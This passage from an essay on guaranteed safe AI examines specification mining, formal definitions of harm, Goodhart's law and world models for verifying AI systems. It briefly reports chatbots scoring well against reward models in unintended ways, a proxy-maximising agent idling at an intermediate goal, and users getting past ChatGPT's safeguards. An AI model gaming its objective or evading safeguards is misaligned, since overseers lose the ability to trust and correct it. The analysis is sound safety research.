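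Some researchers have used extracted programs as safeguards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that takes over from a neural network whenever the network chooses an action that could lead into an unsafe region. The safeguard's designers have to define the unsafe region themselves.

### Inferring a specification from the code

Software engineers have long tried to produce specifications automatically from existing programs. They call this specification mining, or invariant inference when they are looking for facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. One older tool, Houdini, fills in templates with the program's variables to get a long list of candidate statements, then deletes those that a verifier refutes. Another, Daikon, runs the program many times, records the values of its variables and outputs candidate invariants that fit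 all the runs. More recently, researchers have used language models to write specifications from code.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 782 short Java programs. Together, the tools and six language models produced 14,936 specifications that the verifier accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the output. In 1,888 cases, the model had returned the program with no specification, so there was nothing for the verifier to reject. In another 5.6%, the model had altered the program.

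Many of the others were weak. One program in the collection swaps uppercase and lowercase letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model's specification for it required only that each lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would also have passed. Misu and colleagues checked whether the accepted specifications allowed correct outputs and ruled out incorrect ones. Only 35.6% did both in most cases. Several of the language models were old by 2026, and newer ones may do better. When the researchers gave three coding agents feedback from such checks, all three wrote adequate specifications for more of the programs.

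Distilled code would probably be harder to mine for specifications than most code, because it lacks the names programmers choose to tell other people what a program is for. The variables in the extracted adder, for example, are called a, b, c and d. A language model that sees the name BinarySearch can guess the program's purpose without following the code, so Misu and colleagues replaced all the program names with neutral ones.

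Even with better tools, a mined specification describes what the program does, including its mistakes. For code without loops, a tool can calculate the strongest postcondition, which is the most precise true statement about the code's result. *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (2025) presents a tool that does this and then uses a language model to help with the loops. Every program satisfies its own strongest postcondition, whether or not it is safe. So a proof that D meets a specification mined from D is no evidence that D is safe.

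Imagine that a clinic wants every baby under three months old with a temperature of 38 °C or more to go to hospital, but the network has learned to use 39 °C. Mining the distilled code would produce this:

if age < 3 months and temperature ≥ 39 °C, the advice is "Go to hospital now."

The verifier would accept it, because it is true of the code. The best use of mined specifications seems to be giving people short, exact statements to accept or reject. A doctor who read this one might notice the 39, but only if they already knew the number should be 38.

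Even when the program makes no mistakes, its code doesn't show which parts of its behaviour matter. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a specification, which contains only what the user cares about, from a translation of the program into a formal language, which also contains the details of one implementation. For example, the emergency-room program that sorts patients by urgency may happen to keep equally urgent patients in order of arrival. The code would be the same whether the hospital considers this essential for fairness or has never thought about it.

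Dalrymple and colleagues run into this problem in one of their examples, in which an AI system rewrites old software as verified code. Their specification is the "intended function" of the old software, together with the absence of bugs. They want to infer the intended function from the old code, but they assume that code contains bugs, and one can't tell from the code alone which behaviours are bugs. They also want the AI system to work out the specification interactively with the software's stakeholders, who could say which behaviours are unintended.

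### Learned predicates in readable code

The baby's age and temperature are numbers, so the clinic's rule about them is easy to state exactly. Much of what a neural network does is harder to describe. Here is an invented example of what distilled code for a clinic's advice service might look like, with comments marking which lines have an exact specification:

```python
def advise(age_months, temp_c, photo, message):
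    if temp_c < 30 or temp_c > 45:             # exact
        return "Take the temperature again."
    if age_months < 3 and temp_c >= 38:        # exact
        return "Go to hospital now."
    if shows_rash(photo) > 0.82:               # not exact
        return "Go to hospital now."
    if sounds_dangerous(message) > 0.61:       # not exact
        return "Call a doctor today."
    return home_care(message)                  # not exact
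```

The functions shows_rash and sounds_dangerous are learned predicates, so training rather than a definition determines which inputs count as a rash or as dangerous. The function home_care, which writes a reply, is also learned.

A prover could easily show that every baby under three months with a recorded temperature between 38 and 45 °C gets the hospital message. It would not need to analyze the learned functions, because the program returns before it reaches them. It could also show that the program never calls home_care when the danger score is above 0.61. Both guarantees would be much harder to get from the weights.

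The clinic would also like to know that the program catches every dangerous rash. As a start, it might try to prove this:

for every photo p, if p shows a rash, then shows_rash(p) > 0.82.

The prover needs a definition of "p shows a rash". A colour photo of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of three million numbers, and nobody knows how to specify exactly which of these lists show a rash. Defining a rash as whatever scores above 0.82 would reduce the theorem to "if the score is above 0.82, then the score is above 0.82." The function's name doesn't supply a definition either, because the program would behave identically if the function were called f17. Some researchers deliberately put learned predicates into specifications, which raises separate questions about how far to trust those predicates.

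Reading the inside of shows_rash might not help either. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a short program for a standard exercise in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One of its lines is:

```python
y0 = 0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1] + 0.575
```

Here s[0] is the car's position and s[1] is its velocity. The program calculates three scores like this one and takes the action with the highest. Since both inputs have a physical meaning, a patient reader can work out when the car will push left. A rash detector might apply the same kind of arithmetic to millions of pixels, and a reader could follow every step without learning what a rash is. Kohler and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of an interpretable program, and that a small network can be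 easier to read than a very large decision tree.

An experiment with handwritten digits suggests how hard it is to put a visual concept into explicit rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a digit-recognising network without seeing any images. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and its three networks were right about 50% of the time on average. They recognised only about a fifth of the 9s. A simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit scores 82%, and a trained network of the same size scores 97%. Astra had to answer in a single reply with no tools, so this is weak evidence about what careful experts could do. But most people would have thought they knew what a 9 looks like, and "dangerous" is a much harder concept to put into rules.

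The strongest reply to this argument is that a specification for a whole system doesn't always have to define what the system's parts detect. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can state what it means for a self-driving car to be safe even when they can't say what it means for its object detector to be correct. They can require that the car never hit a pedestrian, without describing how pedestrians look to a camera. The clinic could likewise require that every child with meningitis reach a hospital within a few hours, which avoids defining a rash. But this is an outcome property, so to prove it the clinic would need a world model that covers how often meningitis causes a rash, how the rash looks in parents' photos and whether parents follow the advice.

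### Should people try to understand the policy or the world?

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do in each situation. Distillation is an attempt to make the policy readable so that people can prove things about it directly. The main approach in guaranteed safe AI is to write a readable world model and have a verifier check the policy or its outputs against it, leaving the policy as it is if necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world model will often be easier to make readable than the policy, because it may be simpler.

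They give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a policy that plays it well. Suppose we want a chess program never to allow checkmate on the opponent's next move if it can avoid doing so. A checker that contains only the rules can enforce this on any chess program, however incomprehensible. It lists the opponent's legal replies to the proposed move and looks for a checkmate. If it finds one, it tries the program's other legal moves in the same way. With about 30 legal moves on each side, this means checking about 900 positions, which a computer can do almost instantly. Proving that the policy itself always avoids such moves could require understanding how it chooses a move in every possible position.

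Their other example is Euclidean geometry, whose axioms are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. The program has to find promising steps, while a proof checker needs only the axioms and the rules of logic.

Both examples favour the world model, because people invented chess and wrote down the axioms of geometry, whereas nobody wrote the rules for how a fever develops. For an AI system that diagnoses diseases, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that describes the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. That model would be far more complicated than the clinic's short program, even counting the program's learned functions. A thermostat's rule is likewise simpler than a model of how heat flows through a house. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that reading the policy may be easier where a good enough world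 model can't be built, and call the choice in any domain "ultimately an empirical question".

The two approaches can also overlap, because a distilled policy may contain parts of a world model. The Breakout network, for example, has units that predict where the ball will land, so its policy contains a small model of the game. People who distil a policy would have to check any such parts independently. A model of Breakout taken from this network would leave out the bricks.

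If the clinic chooses to read the policy and has no world model, it can prove only properties of the program itself, such as that a feverish newborn's parents get the hospital message. Whether this keeps newborns safe depends on how fever affects newborns and how hospitals treat it. The doctors who wrote the requirement know about both, so they have a world model of sorts, but a prover can't use it because it is only in their heads.

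With a formal world model, the clinic can ask about outcomes, but it still has to say which ones are acceptable. The rules of chess define checkmate, but a model of the human body would include temperatures, infections and deaths without defining which outcomes are acceptable. For their diagnostic system, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for "precise and effective treatment recommendations", a reasonable description but not yet a formula. Suppose the model predicts that sending every feverish child to hospital would prevent one death a year and cause forty infections. The clinic would have to decide whether that counts as harm before anyone could prove that its program causes no harm.

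## Why is "causes no harm" so hard to write as a formula?

Philosophers have had so little success in defining harm that in 2012 one of them, Ben Bradley, called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern quote him in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) but still propose a formal definition. They argue that an autonomous system needs one, although people can follow "do no harm" with only an informal idea of what it means. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, give a simplified version of this definition and call it an appealing starting point for a safety specification.

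### Causal models

Harm is something an event causes, so the definition starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables. Most of the variables have an equation that calculates their value from the values of others. The rest get their values from outside the model.

Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant about a child's fever. A small causal model of what follows has four variables:

- I is 1 if the child has a bacterial infection. Its value comes from outside the model.
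- A is the assistant's reply, either "wait" or "see a doctor".
- V is 1 if the parent takes the child to a doctor. Its equation makes V equal to 1 exactly when A is "see a doctor".
- O is the outcome. If I = 1 and V = 0, the child spends a week in hospital. If I = 1 and V = 1, the child recovers at home on antibiotics.

Suppose the child has an infection and the assistant replies "wait", so the child ends up in hospital. To find out what a different reply would have done, we set A to "see a doctor", keep the value of I fixed and recalculate everything that depends on A. With that reply, the child recovers at home.

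### Comparing the outcome with a default

The definition needs two more ingredients. One is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The other is a default utility d, which represents how well things normally go for a person in that situation. Beckers and colleagues' definition then has two conditions. If an event X = x leads to outcome o, it harms a person when:

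1. u(o) < d, and
2. for some alternative x′, the fact that X was x and not x′ caused o instead of a better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).

If the week in hospital has a utility of 0.4 and the recovery at home 0.9, the second condition holds because the other reply would have led to a better outcome. If the default is 0.7, the first condition also holds, since 0.4 is less than 0.7, and the assistant harmed the child. If the default is 0.3, the same reply with the same consequences did no harm. The parents might argue for 0.7 because a nurse would normally have spotted the danger by phone, while the company might argue for 0.3 because many families who use its assistant have no nurse to call.

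Without a default, every failure to help would count as harm. Beckers and colleagues use a stock example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed him. If the default is that Robin doesn't get the clubs, Batman's decision leaves him no worse off than the default and so correctly counts as harmless.

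*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) turns the yes-or-no definition into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

where o′ is the contrasting outcome that makes this number largest. In the fever example, a default of 0.7 gives 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With a default of 1 the harm is 0.5, because the formula never blames the assistant for missing an outcome that no reply could have achieved. The paper illustrates this with a diner who owes a customary tip of $20 but has only $5 in cash. If she leaves all $5, she does the waiter no harm.

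The clinic can now write down the theorem it wants:

for every situation that the world model allows, and every person affected, the harm done by the program's reply is 0.

This is a real formula, but a verifier can use it only after someone has supplied the utilities, the defaults and the world model.

### Default actions

A few months earlier, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, had published a different definition, which compares an action with a default action. Their starting point is the most widely accepted account in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The amount of harm is the average of

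max(0, u(what the default action would have led to) − u(what happened)).

They take an average because one often can't be sure what the default action would have led to. The two definitions disagree about the fever example:

| What the reply "wait" is compared with | Amount of harm |
|---|---|
| Default utility of 0.7 (Beckers and colleagues) | 0.3 |
| Default utility of 0.3 (Beckers and colleagues) | 0 |
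| Default action "see a doctor" (Richens and colleagues) | 0.5 |
| Default action "wait" (Richens and colleagues) | 0 |

As in the last row, the definition gives a harm of zero whenever an agent takes the default action. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. The doctor has accidentally harmed the patient, but if the guidelines are the default, the definition gives a harm of zero. Likewise, if standard practice were the default for an AI system, copying it would never count as harm, however bad the practice.

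Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, and that it is too hard to compute for anything but simple models. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, and the time it takes probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They don't expect this to matter, because they think people will mostly use small models. A model for a lawsuit about one car crash may well be small, but a model of everyone who might act on a chatbot's advice would be large.

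### When something else would have done it anyway

Both definitions depend on what it means to cause something. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues use this test in their appendix but note that the real definition of causation is more complicated.

The complication matters when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so by the simple test the heart attack did not cause his death and did him no harm.

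The fuller definition lets us hold some variables at the values they really had while we change the suspected cause. Let H = 1 if Batman has a heart attack and C = 1 if the cannonball hits him. The equations are:

- S = H (his heart stops if he has a heart attack),
- K = C and not S (the cannonball kills him only if his heart is still beating),
- D = S or K (he dies if either of these happens).

In the story, H and C are both 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If we change only H to 0, K becomes 1 and the man still dies. But K was 0 in the story because the man was already dead when the cannonball hit him. If we hold K at 0 and set H to 0, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

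Beckers and colleagues give a higher-stakes version, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp it mistook for a rebel base. Rebels were about to kill everyone in the camp, so by the simple test the drone harmed nobody. If an AI system's safety specification relied on that test, the system could kill anyone who was about to die anyway without violating it.

Even the fuller definition has a gap. Suppose a patient swallows two drugs at the same moment, each recommended by a different company's assistant, and each drug alone would have killed him. Neither drug acted first, so there is no variable like K to hold at 0. If we take away one recommendation, the patient still dies, so the definition counts only the two together as the cause. Each company could then prove that its own assistant did no harm. Richens and colleagues' formula also gives zero harm for each recommendation if the default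 is to recommend nothing. A specification could forbid any reply that is part of a cause of harm, a notion that Beckers and colleagues define, but its writer would have to think of this case beforehand.

### Who sets the utilities, the defaults and the alternatives?

The example of Batman's golf clubs has the same causal structure as a diner deciding not to tip. Beckers and colleagues think that not tipping harms a waiter in America, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The equations and utilities can be identical in both cases, so only the default distinguishes them. Beckers and colleagues also treat the dispute over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life as a disagreement about the default, and they give no general method for choosing one.

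The list of alternative actions can matter as much as the default. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence instead and injures its driver, Bob. Suppose being unhurt has a utility of 1, the injury from the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0. If the model contains only two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car chose the better one. Bob says the car should have warned him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If we add "warn Bob" to the model and believe him, the car had an action available with a utility of 1.

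Under the fuller definition of causation, the car harms Bob in both models if the default is that he is unhurt. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. The car strictly harms Bob only in the model that includes the warning.

Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, because it shows people exactly what they disagree about. That is a good reason to use the definition in court, where a judge can hear both sides and choose, but a verifier needs the choice before the program runs. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally settle its risk criteria by collective deliberation. People might manage this for a self-driving car, which faces similar situations each time. But a general assistant answers questions about tips, tumours and divorces, which call for different defaults,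 so somebody would have to write a rule that produces an acceptable default for every situation.

### Borderline cases

Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" vague because it has disputed borderline cases. For example, an assistant that tells a novelist her book is dull may ruin her week but improve her next draft. The formula still needs an exact cutoff. If the default is 0.7, an outcome of 0.699 can be harm and one of 0.701 can't, although nobody can measure a ruined week that precisely.

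In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues allow the default to be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring presents worth $15 to $20, a cheaper present is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. This is closer to how people think, but it has two sharp boundaries instead of one.

### Small risks to many people

Almost any advice carries some risk. If the specification requires zero risk, an assistant can't even suggest driving to the pharmacy. If it allows each reply a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, an assistant that answers a billion questions could kill a thousand people without violating the specification.

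Adding up expected harm across everyone seems the obvious solution, but it conflicts with many people's judgements. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compares three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Norcross claims that most people consider the single death worse than any number of headaches. He claims they also consider the third event worse than the single death when the risk comes from a poisonous gas, but consider the headaches worse than the third event when the risk comes from driving to buy headache tablets. These judgments form a circle, which no sum of harms can reproduce.

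Beckers and colleagues answer that people judge the two risks differently, treating the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerating the risk from the gas. They therefore pass each probability through a weighting function w before adding up:

weighted harm = the sum, over all possible situations s, of w(probability of s) × (harm in s).

Suitable weights remove the circle. Setting the weight w to 0 for very small probabilities also explains why people want driverless cars that travel at the speed limit, even after hearing that driving at 80% of it would halve the risk of a fatal accident from one in a million to one in two million.

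Treating very small risks as zero may describe how people react, but it seems dangerous to put in a safety specification. If a car company treats a risk of one in two million per trip as zero, a hundred million trips will produce about fifty deaths that its formula does not count. People's reactions to risk can also cause deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which significantly increased deaths. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that a policy-maker has to weigh how people actually judge risks against how they should.

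A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, it matters whether they were harmed at random or all belong to one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty α whenever the average harm in some group exceeds the average in the whole population by more than β. People would have to choose α and β and list all the protected groups in advance.

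### Trading harms against benefits

Richens and colleagues motivate their definition of harm with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

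For the same two treatments, Beckers and colleagues calculate that 16% and 20% of patients are harmed. They compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and take being cured as the default. Treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients, because 20% die under it and 80% of those would have survived under Treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills 20%, and they count all of those deaths as harm. They object that under Richens and colleagues' choice of default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. By their own method, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46%, because half the patients would die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those. The two groups therefore get different answers to a textbook problem, even though every probability in it is known.

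To balance harm against benefit, Richens and colleagues maximise

expected utility − λ × expected harm,

where λ, the harm aversion, is a number that someone has to choose. With λ = 0 the two treatments tie at 0.8, and with λ = 1 Treatment 1 wins by 0.8 to 0.7. They also applied the formula to data from trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, measuring harm against a dose of zero. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit of treatment by only 2%. This is a good reason to measure harm separately from utility, even with an imperfect definition.

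A safety specification can't simply minimise harm, though. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient whose medication keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5, and an operation that would cure her but might kill her. If the risk of death is 1% and she has grown used to her condition, so that the default utility is 0.5, the medication has an expected harm of 0 and the operation 0.005. Minimising expected harm would therefore mean choosing medication for life over a 99% chance of a cure.

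Maximising total utility would require a hospital to kidnap Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by making everyone's present state of health the default, so that leaving Billy alone harms no one. But this formula protects Billy only if the person who sets the default already wants to protect him. If the default for everybody is being alive, leaving him alone harms five people and killing him harms one.

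### Delayed effects

The model has a single outcome variable, and its designers have to decide how far into the future that variable extends. A patient may be worse off a month after starting chemotherapy than if she had refused it, but alive five years later because of it. If the variable covers only the first year, a drug that causes cancer after twenty years can satisfy the specification.

With no cut-off, someone has to decide how much distant effects count. Economists often discount them by a fixed percentage a year. At 5%, a harm in twenty years counts for 38% of the same harm today, and a harm in a hundred years for less than 1%. Beckers and colleagues observe that the long argument about discounting the welfare of future generations also applies to harm once the definition contains a utility function. The definition doesn't settle that argument.

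### Harm through other people's choices

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, yet Alice has clearly harmed him. Richens and colleagues get this result by ignoring the fact that Alice's theft stopped Eve's. They block the causal path from Alice's action to Eve's and measure the direct harm along the remaining path. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principle for deciding which paths to block, so a modeller can choose whichever paths produce the answer they want.

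Richens and colleagues' paper describes two stories with identical causal models. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, but the philosophers who devised this problem argue that she did not harm him in the second. A formula that uses only the causal model must give the same answer for both.

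This difficulty is especially serious for a chatbot, since it affects the world almost entirely through people who decide to act on its replies. If the specification blocks every path through a human choice, explaining how to poison a reservoir counts as harmless, because the harm depends on the poisoner's choice. If it blocks none, explaining how locks work counts as harmful whenever a reader uses the explanation to commit a burglary. Most people would want something in between that considers what the user intended, what the assistant could have known and how easily the user could have found the information elsewhere, but neither definition includes any of these factors.

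### Goodhart's law

A designer might replace harm with a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the number of patients who return to hospital within a month. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match our judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a hospital can reduce the number of returning patients by refusing to readmit them instead of curing them.

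Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person and an AI agent in a world with limited resources. The person cares about several features of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions under which pursuing any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

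A small invented example shows how this can happen. A clinic has ten hours of nursing time a day, of which a go to fevers and b to everything else, so a + b = 10. What people want is

U = ln a + ln b,

which falls without limit as either number approaches zero. The AI system that plans the nurses' day has the objective of maximising a.

| a (hours on fevers) | b (hours on everything else) | U |
|---|---|---|
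| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The proxy works at first, and anyone who tested the system between a = 2 and a = 5 would conclude that raising a is good for patients. The damage occurs at higher values of a, when the system takes the last minutes from everything the objective leaves out.

The missing part can be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a final goal, worth a reward of M, by passing through an intermediate one. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being at the intermediate goal. After each visit to the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If M is 100 and the wait is about a thousand steps with no reward, going for the final goal earns about 0.1 per step and staying at the intermediate goal earns 5,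 so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the person can do better by making the objective refer to the full state of the world or by updating it over time. The first remedy requires the complete description that the person lacked. The second is more practical. For example, a clinic could review its objective every month. But updating helps less when the first serious mistake is irreversible.

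As a partial defence, Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has nothing to gain by pushing further. A rule that a must be at least 4 is safer than an instruction to maximise a. But the system will usually be maximising something else, such as the number of customers, and it will look for ways to do so that the specification allows. If the rule is the only protection patients have, b can still fall to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning.

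### Does every approach need a formal objective?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that these difficulties are not unique to guaranteed safe AI. They argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal safety specification, or at least a formalisation of what the system should optimise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) also describes the problem in general terms. It compares AI designers to people who write contracts, because both lose some of what they want when they translate it into something that can guide behaviour.

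The usual way of training chatbots is the obvious test of this reply, because nobody writes a definition of harm. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to score well with that network. The second network turns text into a number, so it is a formal objective, even though no one can read it. The chatbot can learn to get high scores in ways that its makers didn't intend, so the reply is correct on this point.

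A theorem by Richens and colleagues also supports this. They call an action strictly harmful if another action would have been at least as useful and less harmful. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, the effects of actions can change so that maximising the objective leads to strictly harmful actions, even after retraining. This includes objectives learned from human feedback. Suppose human raters give an extra penalty to deaths after Treatment 2 because it sometimes kills. If the disease later evolves so that only Treatment 1 kills, the penalty is on the wrong treatment. The theorem shows that such a change is possible, not that it is likely, and it relies on their own definition of harm.

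Other methods have no formal objective for harm. A doctor can read each reply before the patient sees it, and testers can try to provoke bad answers. The doctor may recognise a harmful reply without being able to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues object that such methods offer no guarantee. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

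That is a fair criticism of testing, but it doesn't make the specification any easier to write. Approaches that rely on judgement also cope better with a bad definition, because a rater who meets an unexpected case can still say that something is wrong. A proof checker only checks the system against the definition it is given, so if the definition is bad, it may certify a dangerous system. Other approaches may also need a formal objective, but one that promises a guarantee depends more on getting that objective right.

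### Levels of safety specification

Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on a full definition of harm. They arrange the ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The clinic examples here are invented:

| Level | How people specify safety | Example for a clinic's advice program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They don't. | The clinic switches the program on. |
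| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system by intuition and preference. | Doctors read sample replies and mark the worrying ones. |
| 2 | They write the specification in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it. | A second model checks replies against "Do not harm patients." |
| 3 | They write formal rules by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. | Every baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more gets the hospital message. |
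| 4 | They write the top level in logic, and neural networks connect its concepts to the physical world. | Every child whose photo a network classifies as a dangerous rash gets the hospital message. |
| 5 | AI writes the specification in parts, and people audit every part. | AI drafts a thousand medical rules, and doctors check each one. |
| 6 | They write formal rules by hand for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to express. | No reply harms a patient, with "harms" fully defined. |
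| 7 | The specification encodes everything humans might want, in every context. | Nobody has written an example. |

Engineers routinely write Level 3 specifications for robots, drones and medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues think that writing more ambitious ones by hand may still be feasible, and they cite work by Beckers and colleagues as a partial attempt. They call building the definition of harm into a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge."

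Writing u and d correctly for a general assistant would provide most of what Level 7 requires, even though the definition looks like Level 6 because it fits in two lines and concerns only harm. For such an assistant, u has to rank every outcome a reply could lead to, for every person it could affect, and d has to give the right standard of comparison in every situation.

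## Does the difficulty move into the model of the world?

If the clinic had settled every utility and every default, its prover would have a definition of which outcomes count as harm, but it would still need a world model to determine which replies lead to them. Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the hard part of the problem has moved into that model.

### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as a combination of four things:

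- The policy π is the AI system itself. It takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes.
- The safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number from 0 to 1.
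- The verifier V computes or estimates that number. It may not be able to find the exact value, so it returns a set of possible values, such as an interval.

In symbols:

π: (O × A)\* × O → Δ(A)

m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]

V: Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1])

A, O and S are the sets of possible actions, observations and world states, and Π and M are the sets of all policies and world models. Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, 𝒫(X) is the set of subsets of X, and the star means a sequence of any length. The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set, such as the numbers from 0.9 to 1.

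Here is an invented example. A child has a bacterial infection, and the clinic's program can reply "wait" or "see a doctor". The world model contains these assumptions:

- A child who sees a doctor has a 1% chance of a serious complication, and one who doesn't has a 20% chance.
- A parent who reads "see a doctor" goes with a probability somewhere between 0.7 and 0.95.
- A parent who reads "wait" goes anyway with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3.

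Let ψ be the lowest chance, over everything the model allows, that the child avoids the complication. For a program that replies "see a doctor", the worst case is that only 70% of parents go:

1 − (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 0.933.

For a program that replies "wait", the worst case is 1 − (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.819. If the clinic requires at least 0.9, the first program passes and the second fails.

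The model uses a single probability for the complication but only a range of probabilities for the parents, because the clinic has no grounds for calling 0.8 more likely than 0.9. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty Knightian uncertainty, and it is why m returns a set of distributions instead of one.

The policy can stay unreadable, but the world model must meet demanding requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possibilities where feasible, so that any error is on the cautious side.

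### From no world model to every possible world

Unlike an input–output property, an outcome property depends on what the world is like. Even the reply "hello" could hurt someone in a world where a bomb is wired to a device that detects the word. A proof that a program never hurts anyone therefore needs premises that exclude such worlds, and the world model supplies them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The clinic examples are again invented:

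| Level | How people model the world | Example for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They don't. Their assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design. | The clinic trains its program on old conversations and hopes that new patients resemble old ones. |
| 1 | They train a black-box simulator. | A neural network predicts what happens to a child after each reply. |
| 2 | AI learns to generate causal models with probabilities, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written. | AI proposes thousands of accounts of how a fever develops, and researchers check how likely it considers the standard one. |
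| 3 | Human experts audit the whole of one or more causal models, which AI may have helped to write. | Doctors check every variable, equation and probability. |
| 4 | They prove that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. | A proof connects "infection" and "fever" to the behaviour of atoms. |
| 5 | They use no world model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world. | No reply contains a password from a given list. |

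Level 5 ranks highest because no fact about the world can undermine such a guarantee. But as the bomb example shows, no program that communicates with people could meet a specification against harm at that level. Designers can mix levels within one system, using strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people it deals with.

A sound abstraction omits details of a system but still covers everything the system can do. The counter from earlier shows 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. A model that records only whether the number is even or odd has two states instead of four. It can't predict whether the next number will be 0 or 2, but it is enough to prove that the counter never shows 3. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, similarly distinguishes accuracy from exactness in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and argues that a guarantee needs accuracy first. For example,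 a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact.

### The critics' case

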